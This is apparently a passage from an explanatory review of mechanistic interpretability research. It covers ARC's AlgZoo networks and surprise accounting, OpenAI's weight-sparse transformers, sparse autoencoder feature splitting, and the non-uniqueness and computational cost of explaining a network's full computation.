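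Nanda and colleagues found signs of this algorithm throughout the network. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies (values of *k*) were prominent in the embedding matrix, and the later layers used five of those. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula that used a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas' values raised the loss by only 3%. The formula for the scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss significantly, whereas removing everything else cut it by 70%.

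The researchers also used the explanation to study how the network learned, recalculating the loss at each stage of training with only the five frequencies. This loss began to fall well before accuracy on new pairs jumped, so the rotation algorithm was already forming while the network seemed only to have memorised its training data. The jump came as training removed the memorised answers.

The explanation describes an algorithm that the network only approximates, since the formulas fit 79 of the neurons less well and removing the parts that the explanation leaves out improves the network's performance.

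The explanation also applies to fewer networks than it first seemed to. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms for the same task. MLPs with one hidden layer used every available frequency, while Nanda and colleagues' transformers used three to eight. The paper proposes a more abstract algorithm to unify these cases. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had already extended the analysis beyond sines and cosines, which are specific to modular addition, to cover other operations such as combining two ways of shuffling a set of objects.

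Multiplication modulo a prime number looked harder to explain than addition because networks trained on it seemed to use all the frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analyzing the networks with frequencies suited to addition. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3<sup>2</sup> and 6 is 3<sup>3</sup>, so their product is 3<sup>5</sup>, which is 5. Arranging the inputs by exponent shows that the network uses only a few frequencies. A network that looks unreadable may therefore be simple when described in terms nobody has tried. Here the right terms came from well-known mathematics, but nobody has comparable mathematics for most of what a language model does.

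### An explanation as an estimate of accuracy

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC offers them as test cases for explaining whole networks. It thinks researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding very complicated models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

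ARC defines an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of its loss, though in practice it estimates the closely related accuracy. Making a mechanistic estimate means deducing it from the network's structure instead of running the network on examples and counting mistakes. For a network that chooses among ten numbers, 10% is a crude mechanistic estimate of accuracy. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues also derive accuracy from the weights, but they must guarantee a minimum accuracy, whereas an estimate only has to be close.

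One way to judge an estimate is to compare its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimation can always do at least as well as sampling if it has suitable advice about the network, and calls this the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

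The stricter test is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much about the network remains unexpected. A fact with a probability of one half adds 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 2,048 adds 11. The total includes every surprising fact checked as part of the explanation, plus whatever is still surprising about the network's accuracy given that explanation. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Unlike most measures of coverage, this test penalises an explanation that succeeds by listing a huge number of separate facts.

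### Ten parameters

ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and update the same few neurons after each:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t\big), \qquad \text{logits} = W^{oh}h_n$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the next number, *h<sub>t</sub>* is the list of neuron activations, which all start at zero, and *n* is the length of the sequence. The smallest network that ARC analysed has two neurons and takes two numbers as input, so it only has to identify the smaller one. Its three matrices have 2, 4 and 4 entries.

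Multiplying everything that enters a neuron by a positive number, and dividing everything that leaves it by the same number, doesn't change what a ReLU network computes. ARC used this freedom to make the input weights exactly 1 and −1. The weights between the neurons then have the form

$$W^{hh} = \begin{pmatrix} -p & q \\ r & -s \end{pmatrix}$$

where *p* and *s* are between 0 and 1, and *q* and *r* are at least 1. Call the neurons' final activations *A* and *B*. If *x*<sub>0</sub> is positive, they are

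$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - p\,x_0), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(r\,x_0 - x_1)$$

If *x*<sub>0</sub> is negative, *q* replaces *p* and *s* replaces *r*. The signs of the output weights ensure that the logit for *x*<sub>1</sub> minus the logit for *x*<sub>0</sub> is

$$\Delta = vB - uA$$

with *u* and *v* both positive. The network is right if Δ is negative whenever *x*<sub>1</sub> is larger and positive whenever *x*<sub>0</sub> is larger.

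Each neuron can be on or off, which divides the possible inputs into six regions. Within each region, Δ is a linear function of the two numbers.

| Sign of *x*<sub>0</sub> | Region | Active neurons | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | *x*<sub>1</sub> > *rx*<sub>0</sub> | *A* | *u*(*px*<sub>0</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>) |
| Positive | *px*<sub>0</sub> < *x*<sub>1</sub> < *rx*<sub>0</sub> | *A* and *B* | (*up* + *vr*)*x*<sub>0</sub> − (*u* + *v*)*x*<sub>1</sub> |
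| Positive | *x*<sub>1</sub> < *px*<sub>0</sub> | *B* | *v*(*rx*<sub>0</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>) |
| Negative | *x*<sub>1</sub> > *sx*<sub>0</sub> | *A* | *u*(*qx*<sub>0</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>) |
| Negative | *qx*<sub>0</sub> < *x*<sub>1</sub> < *sx*<sub>0</sub> | *A* and *B* | (*uq* + *vs*)*x*<sub>0</sub> − (*u* + *v*)*x*<sub>1</sub> |
| Negative | *x*<sub>1</sub> < *qx*<sub>0</sub> | *B* | *v*(*sx*<sub>0</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>) |

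The network makes no mistakes where only one neuron is active. In the top row, for example, *x*<sub>1</sub> is larger than *x*<sub>0</sub> because *r* is at least 1, and Δ is negative because *x*<sub>1</sub> is also larger than *px*<sub>0</sub>.

Where both neurons are active, the two numbers can be equal, and Δ should change sign exactly where they are equal. That requires the coefficients of *x*<sub>0</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub> to be the same size. In the trained network they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. If the coefficient of *x*<sub>0</sub> is slightly too large, the network treats *x*<sub>0</sub> = 1 as larger than *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1.0003.

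These mistakes fill two thin wedges in the plane of possible inputs, one for positive numbers and one for negative. Each wedge is about 1/4,096 of a radian wide. ARC draws both inputs from a standard normal distribution, which makes every direction in the plane equally likely. The error rate is therefore

$$\frac{1/2048}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision. The analysis also shows how to build a perfect network by hand. If *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* are all 1 and the output weights are all 1 or −1, then Δ is exactly 2(*x*<sub>0</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>).

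ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise in this explanation, after which almost nothing about the accuracy remains surprising. Checking the signs of the ten parameters accounts for 10 bits, and checking whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 adds 4. Comparing the two coefficients in each of the four regions with one active neuron adds another 4. Finding that the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2<sup>11</sup> in each of the other two regions adds the remaining 22.

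The count isn't exact. The table shows that the four comparisons follow from the sizes of *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, so leaving them out would bring the count to about 36 bits. ARC also didn't measure how many bits of optimisation went into the network. It argues that 40 is plausible because training probably had to push the coefficients towards equality, and on that basis it is fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding.

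Checking regions one by one would not work for much larger networks, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The surprise would soon exceed the number of bits needed to write down the weights.

### Thirty-two parameters, then 432

The next network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC shortened the analysis by using approximate symmetries in the weights, which let one calculation cover several regions. The estimates were about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the smaller one. It again used what it had learned to build a better network by hand, which is 99.99% accurate.

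The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. There are far too many regions to check, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable jobs. Neurons 2 and 4 are nearly independent of the rest, and together they keep track of the largest number so far. After each new number *x*, their activations become approximately

$$N_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(N_2 + N_4), \qquad N_4' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - N_2 - N_4)$$

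If the sequence begins 3, 1, 5, the pair (*N*<sub>2</sub>, *N*<sub>4</sub>) goes from (0, 3) to (3, 0) to (3, 2). The pairs sum to 3, 3 and 5, which is the largest number seen so far at each step.

Neuron 7 computes how far the newest number falls below that maximum. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same but leave one recent number out of the maximum. This helps find the second-largest number, which is the maximum when the largest number is left out. ARC extended the idea to all ten positions and built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

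ARC considers its explanation of the network incomplete because it doesn't yield an estimate of the network's accuracy, which is 95.3%. The explanation gives approximate formulas for five of the 16 neurons, which would be a respectable result in most circuit research, but the formulas' errors grow as the neurons become more complex. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its handmade network.

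ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does, using the same amount of computation. Running the network on 10,000 random sequences takes about 29 million multiplications and typically gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. To make sure a good result isn't luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the error over many altered networks.

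At least two readers on LessWrong tried. One closely fitted four of the neurons with a linear formula based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The other, Keane, sorted most of the neurons into "comparators", "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons". When Keane set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, the network was right every time, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by smaller numbers.

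Keane then worked out which neurons are active after the large inputs arrive. Once that pattern is known, the remaining steps reduce to one linear map for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. This is progress, but it isn't yet the estimate ARC asked for, which would require deducing such patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane was unsure whether the work met ARC's request.

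The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (June 2026) still describes the problem as hard for trained networks, "even for tiny models". ARC is therefore starting with random weights and hopes to adapt its methods to each step of training later. Contestants receive the weights of a random MLP and must estimate its average output using limited computation. The second phase, which closed on October 17, used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

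*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that ARC's methods beat sampling on wide random networks but break down as the number of layers grows. According to the paper, methods for trained networks will probably need the training history as well as the final weights. If so, the final weights alone may not be enough to explain a trained network efficiently.

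### Training language models to be readable

Leo Gao and five colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. With so few connections per neuron, a model can't easily spread a concept across many places, and the weights set to zero can't cause interference.

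They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used an optimiser to search for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. Everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on the task.

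The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, which makes the model more likely to predict the matching mark.

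Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head uses a high average to detect a nested list. In simplified form, two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The researchers therefore predicted that a long nested list would make the model close only one bracket. This happened even with the whole model running, and the same method produced the error in ordinary models of similar ability. The successful prediction is better evidence for the explanation than a low loss on the original task, because the researchers had not used this failure to find the circuit.

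However, the researchers chose to explain circuits that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so someone might find it without knowing the task. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and components left out of the simplified account add 1,217 more. Comprehensive interpretability would require tracing such a circuit without data from the task, and the researchers doubt that anyone could.

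### Parts chosen at random

The paper says only that randomly selected nodes seem "somewhat interpretable". In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this more systematically by sampling individual nonzero weights from the MLP layers. They set each weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short Python function describing those places. For one weight, they were places where the current word was "import" or "from".

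They then tested the description on new text. They removed the weight everywhere except where the function was true, and calculated a loss-recovered score relative to removing the weight completely. A description passed if keeping the weight only in those places recovered at least 75% of the effect, and keeping it only in the other places recovered no more than 25%. The function also had to be true for no more than half of the text, so a function that was always true would fail.

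About 15% of the sampled weights in the OpenAI model passed the test reliably across ten new samples of text. In a sparse model trained on simple stories, 9.6% did, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary model trained on the same stories and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another ordinary model. Sparse training helps, but even in the best of these models, about 85% of the sampled weights remained unexplained.

That figure probably overstates how many weights are beyond explanation. The functions mostly describe one or two nearby tokens, so they can't express an idea such as "this word refers to a person". The measured rates also changed by up to about 30 percentage points when a different language model wrote the functions. However, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested only when a weight matters, such as at "import", and not what it contributes there.

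### Readable circuits that the model does not use

The isolated circuits may also reflect the model's computation less accurately than they seem to. Drori's replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually give smaller circuits, but it also used the same search to find a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing "when rita went to the woods," with "when" and the same sentence about a boy with "is". That circuit had about 30 nodes and was over 95% accurate. A sensible version of the task, which called for "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes.

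Drori also searched for circuits that complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". In every sentence used for the search, the two people had different genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by picking the opposite of the second person's. Many searches found a circuit that used the second rule, which fails when both people have the same gender. But the full model was right for 81% of same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied on that rule.

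Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training. Removing nodes can change what the remaining ones do, and a search that rewards only accuracy and small size will exploit this. One of the parameter-decomposition researchers suggested adversarial ablation as a remedy. According to the OpenAI paper, full confidence in the circuits will require some version of causal scrubbing.

Another obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that the team accepts the drawback of having to train new models in exchange for clean circuits. The team would like to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and look in them for mechanisms that larger models share. They don't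 expect this approach to produce frontier models.

Researchers have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These preliminary results show that the two models share some representations, but don't establish that they compute everything in the same way.

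### Do small networks have to come first?

ARC argues that researchers will probably need to be able to explain networks with a few hundred parameters easily before they can explain language models with billions. Large language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*, so ARC considers understanding the *AlgZoo* networks "practically a prerequisite" for understanding the larger ones.

Larger networks may have more regular structure. The modular-addition transformer has roughly 227,000 weights, about 500 times as many as ARC's unexplained network, yet researchers understand its algorithm much better. A network's capacity relative to its task may matter more than its size. ARC's handmade solution used 22 neurons, but the trained network has only 16, so training may have made some neurons do several jobs that a wider network would give to separate neurons. This is only a guess, since there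 may be a tidy 16-neuron solution that nobody has found.

Other evidence also suggests that larger networks can be easier to explain. When the OpenAI researchers made their sparse models wider without adding nonzero weights, the models became more capable and easier to interpret. Cammarata's larger versions of InceptionV1 had more specialised neurons rather than more confusing ones. ARC's estimates for random networks also improve relative to sampling as the networks get wider. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so a few statistics can describe the result without anyone having to follow every contribution.

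But large language models are also deep, and ARC's estimates break down in deep networks. Language models also do far more than one task, so even if each mechanism became simpler, the number of mechanisms could grow so fast that the whole model became harder to explain. The OpenAI researchers have not managed to keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

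ARC's word "prerequisite" therefore seems too strong. A language model might find the second-largest number by a cleaner method than the 432-parameter network does, and explaining the language model would require understanding only its own method. ARC's failure is still a warning for larger models. Its researchers found recognisable features and wrote down how they worked, as people hope to do for language models, but could not combine them into an explanation of the whole network. Training wider networks on the same task would help show whether the small size was to blame. If their accuracy became easier to estimate, that would directly support the hope for regular structure. If it did not, understanding the parts alone would seem a poor way to explain a whole network.

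## Why "the full computation graph" has no agreed definition

A network's weights and order of operations exactly specify its full computation graph in the literal sense, but researchers disagree about what a summary of that graph should contain. Even the two-neuron network that computes ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) has several reasonable summaries. "It computes the absolute value" omits the two neurons, which matter to anyone who wants to edit one. If the network only receives positive numbers, "it copies its input" is just as accurate. If one of the output weights were 0.999 instead of 1, researchers would have to decide whether "absolute value" was still an acceptable summary.

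A definition has to specify what the units are, how much detail to give, which inputs to cover, how much error to allow and what counts as a short explanation. Researchers haven't agreed on any of these for large models.

### Six features or nine?

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units don't break down into smaller ones). The paper's tests suggest that sparse autoencoders don't find such a set.

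One test of completeness used eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. Entries from the larger dictionaries were inserted into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing what they represented. Others made it worse, because the smaller dictionary already contained the same information, which was then counted twice.

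"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether the features in an SAE's dictionary were atomic by training a second SAE on their directions. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Such parts often resembled the features in a smaller dictionary. A larger dictionary therefore adds features that a smaller one lacks, but also combines features that the smaller one keeps separate.

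The sparsity penalty explains the merging. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries uses two of them, "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, uses only "blue square". Training therefore favours the nine entries if there is room for them, even though the network represents only six things. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and advise researchers to try several sizes for each task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. Bushnaq and colleagues raise a similar doubt in a footnote, saying that calling anything a network's true mechanisms assumes that such things exist outside toy models.

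Using neurons as the units avoids part of this problem because the architecture fixes their number. This is one attraction of the approach that Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues defend. But neurons may still not match the pieces that later layers use.

The definition of a circuit is no more settled. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that anyone who searches for circuits must choose the smallest pieces in advance, and usually assumes that each piece performs exactly one operation. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) examines a Darwinian picture in which circuits compete to survive training, and finds that its predictions vary greatly with what counts as a circuit. The essay concludes that the confusion comes from questions its author had treated as implementation details, such as where one circuit ends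 and another begins. It sketches an answer, which it acknowledges is incomplete, that groups parts together if training selects them together. Under this answer, the definition of a circuit would depend on how the network learned as well as on its final weights.

### Detail, inputs and errors

Researchers who agreed on the units could still write summaries of very different lengths. For the network that adds modulo 113, "it turns several dials and reads off where they all agree" describes the whole algorithm in one sentence. A researcher who wants to remove one dial needs to know which neurons turn it. Someone who wants to predict the network's rare mistakes also needs to know how the 79 poorly fitting neurons behave. Each account could reasonably count as complete for the person who needed it.

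The range of inputs matters just as much. A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether researchers could divide all the relevant data into small subsets and explain the model on each one, yet still have no explanation of the whole. Separate descriptions cause no problem for the absolute-value network, which copies positive numbers and flips the sign of negative ones, because a simple rule determines which description applies. With 10,000 subsets, though, the rule for choosing among the descriptions might contain most of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring that parts stay harmless on inputs that don't need them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the ambition as reading a network like a computer program, with a description that holds in every context.

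"Every context" is ambiguous too. It could mean the training text, whatever users are likely to type, or any string of tokens. Most strings of tokens are gibberish, and explaining a model's response to them would take a lot of work that few people would value. But attackers do use strange strings, so an explanation that leaves them out would miss some attacks.

The permitted error is also a matter of choice, as interference weights show. Turner, Wu and Batson count a weight as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In the one-layer model they studied, the weight from "IN" to "utions" only ever made predictions worse. An earlier definition from Anthropic instead compares the model's weights with a hidden set of "real" ones that the model was approximating. Under either definition, removing the interference leaves a description of a tidier network than the one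 that exists. That description may be better for understanding what training taught the model, but predicting when the model will fail requires the interference as well.

### 45,543 explanations of one tiny network

Even if researchers agreed on all these choices, they might still not reach a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and count how many fitted. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. An explanation had to describe the network as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and specify where in the network each gate was.

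Two such explanations can fit the same network. Suppose, for example, that neuron P computes *A* + *B*, neuron Q computes 2 − *A* − *B*, and the output is the smaller of the two.

| *A* | *B* | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If any activation above 0 counts as true, P computes "at least one input is true", Q computes "not both", and the output is true when P and Q are both true. If only an activation of 2 counts as true, P computes "both inputs are true", Q computes "neither", and the output is true when P and Q are both false. The two accounts use different gates, and both are correct for all four inputs.

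A researcher can tell the two accounts apart by overwriting P's activation with 2 when *A* is 0 and *B* is 1. The output stays at 1, as the "above 0" account predicts. The other account predicts 0, so it is wrong about how the network works.

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they listed every circuit in the network that could compute XOR by itself, then every consistent way to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 labelings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

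They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms. One computes "at least one" and "not both" and combines them. The other computes "*A* but not *B*" and "*B* but not *A*" and checks whether either is true. The researchers looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the steps of an algorithm would. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways in total.

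As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that fit a network rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such explanation when they started from algorithms, and none did when they started from circuits. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one either.

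The larger totals probably exaggerate the problem. Two circuits count as different even if they differ only by a harmless extra connection. Méloux and colleagues also ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed. The six parts that predicted "her" in the princess example passed that kind of test, but failed when other parts were partly turned back on. A stricter test might therefore eliminate many of the 45,543. The 159 are harder to dismiss because they had already passed tests that used interventions.

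Networks that perform more tasks may also have fewer valid explanations. When the researchers trained a network of fixed size to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. Language models perform far more than four tasks. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, so greater size does not remove the problem. But that network performed only one task, so it doesn't show whether adding tasks would.

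### Matching any network to any algorithm

The search that started from algorithms relied on causal abstraction, a formal definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Researchers match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's internal state. The network counts as implementing the algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. Researchers usually test this by giving a variable the value it would have on another input, making the corresponding swap in the network, and recording how often the two then produce the same output.

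A variable rarely corresponds to a single neuron. Researchers therefore translate the activations into new coordinates, swap some of those, and translate back. They nearly always use a linear translation, such as a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible translation is allowed, then apart from unusual cases, every network that performs a task correctly matches every algorithm for that task.

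The proof mainly assumes that each layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart, and that each possible output can be produced by some activation at each layer. A complicated enough translation can then carry out the algorithm itself. It identifies the original input from the activations and calculates the variable from that input. After the swap, it picks an activation that makes the network give the required output.

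Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations for Pythia language models, using the task of completing sentences with "Mary" or "John". Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a nonlinear translation, models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps, even though these models can't do the task. A linear translation came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

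The proof shows that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In a separate task, even the nonlinear translation matched one of the three algorithms only about half the time, which the researchers attribute to the translation's limited capacity. But the 100% match was measured on sentences held back from training, so the concern also applies in practice.

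Allowing only linear translations excludes these absurd matches, but it assumes that networks represent everything linearly, and some published evidence suggests that they don't. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, since researchers have no principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be. Researchers could count the translation as part of the explanation and prefer simpler translations, though they tried similar remedies for probes without agreeing on one. Some evidence supports the idea here. Simpler translations became sufficient as one of the Pythia models learned the task, so the complexity of the translation provided information about the model that the score didn't.

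*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that probes, SAEs and other methods have produced plausible explanations for random networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis appeared to find activity related to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates, state their uncertainty, and test them against explicit alternatives. This would expose many false explanations, but researchers still couldn't use it to choose between two that fit equally well.

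### Does the explanation have to be unique?

One view is that the lack of an agreed definition doesn't matter as long as people can use an explanation to predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and draw a comparison to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe motion in terms of different basic quantities but give identical predictions.

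The comparison works only for explanations that agree about interventions as well as ordinary inputs. The two accounts of neurons P and Q predict the same outputs until someone edits a neuron. One of them is then wrong, and a researcher who used it to plan the edit would get an unexpected result. If two explanations agreed on every input and edit that anyone cared about, choosing between them would make no practical difference, and they might be two notations for one mechanism.

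This reply makes the goal more achievable, but researchers still have to decide which inputs and edits matter. It also means that there may be no single correct count of a model's mechanisms, even if the effect of removing a particular part is well defined.

### What counts as short

Under the minimum-description-length principle, the best explanation is the one that needs the fewest bits in total, counting both the rule and its exceptions.

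Suppose a neuron is active on some of 1,000 words. Listing whether it is active on each word takes 1,000 bits. The rule "active on words that start with S" might take 60 bits to state and be wrong about five words. Identifying one word out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the rule and its exceptions take 110 bits. A more careful rule might take 100 bits and be wrong about only two words, for a total of 120 bits. The simpler rule is the better explanation, even though it makes more mistakes. The principle therefore also determines how much error to allow, since a more complicated rule is better only if it saves more bits than it adds. ARC's surprise accounting adds up bits similarly.

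The total still depends on what the description is for. In the coloured shapes example, if defining each dictionary entry takes 100 bits, the six-entry dictionary takes 600 bits and the nine-entry one takes 900. Describing a picture with the six entries means specifying which two are active, which takes about 3.9 bits because there are 15 possible pairs. Specifying one of nine entries takes about 3.2 bits. The six entries therefore give a shorter total description for up to about 400 pictures, and the nine give a shorter one for more than that. But if the code also uses the fact that every picture has one colour and one shape, the six entries need only about 3.2 bits per picture as well, so their total is shorter for any number of pictures. A sparsity penalty that counts only active entries would still favour the nine, because they describe each picture with one active entry instead of two.

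Large networks also raise the question of what to describe. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three goals. SAEs are designed to give short descriptions of a network's activations. Their own method, VPD, is designed to give short descriptions of the weights that matter for each input. Researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation, meaning the nonlinear steps that turn inputs into outputs.

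Something can be short in one of these senses and long in another. Recording "this number is prime" as an activation takes one bit, however many steps the network needs to work it out. Counting weights can be just as misleading. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a subcomponent that feeds a layer's 3,072 neurons shifts all their inputs in proportion to a single number. With ReLU neurons, each neuron could switch on at a different value of that number. The subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers to write down whether the layer's response is nearly a straight line or bends thousands of times. Bushnaq and colleagues found early signs that real interactions are simpler than this worst case, but they say they have no principled, general measure of how simple a computation is.

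An explanation's length in bits also doesn't measure whether a person can follow it. For example, a compressed file is shorter than the original document, but people can't read it.

Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest making the amount of detail adjustable. A single decomposition could provide a short description with only the most important parts, and longer ones that add parts until they recover the model's full performance. Researchers could then report how accurate an explanation is at each length without first agreeing on how long a complete one may be.

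### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Even with an exact definition, finding an explanation that meets it could take too long. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) analyses how hard it is for any computer program to answer precise questions about circuits in MLPs.

Finding the smallest set of neurons that gives a network's output on one particular input is hard, even though checking whether a given set does so takes only one run. A network of 60 neurons has more than 10<sup>18</sup> possible sets, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 36 years. Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a circuit of a given size exists is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is always fast for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

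The question becomes harder if the circuit has to match the network on every input. Checking each candidate then requires searching for an input on which it fails, so the program has to run one search inside another. Counting all the qualifying circuits is also intractable in general, so researchers can't expect to repeat the count of 85 on a large network. The question remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

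These worst-case results mean that no method is likely to be fast on every possible network, but the networks people train may be much easier than the hardest ones. Programs routinely solve large practical examples of other NP-complete problems.

Less demanding goals can also take little computation. Adolfi and colleagues show that a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which works and contains at least one neuron it needs, is easy to find for a single input. If a program removes neurons one by one in any order, some removal must break the network, because the full network works and the empty one doesn't. The program can find such a removal among 1,000 neurons in about ten runs by testing the halfway point and repeatedly halving the range. The circuit may still contain hundreds of neurons it doesn't need, so the method guarantees very little about its size. Other researchers are working on stronger guarantees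 for automated circuit discovery, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

### More than anyone can hold in mind

A commenter on Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that full understanding is unattainable if it means that a particular person can answer any question about a model without passing it on to another system. The world is very detailed, models absorb a lot of that detail, and no human can hold it all. Faster computers wouldn't remove this limit. Qwen3-32B, for example, has about 1.6 million neurons. Reading one description a minute for 40 hours a week would take about 13 years, and the reader would then have to remember how the neurons interact. The list would be shorter if features fall into regular families, as Olah hopes.

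A weaker standard would let the person look up details as needed for each question. The commenter replies that answering even one question perfectly would still involve the entire model, because the person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer.

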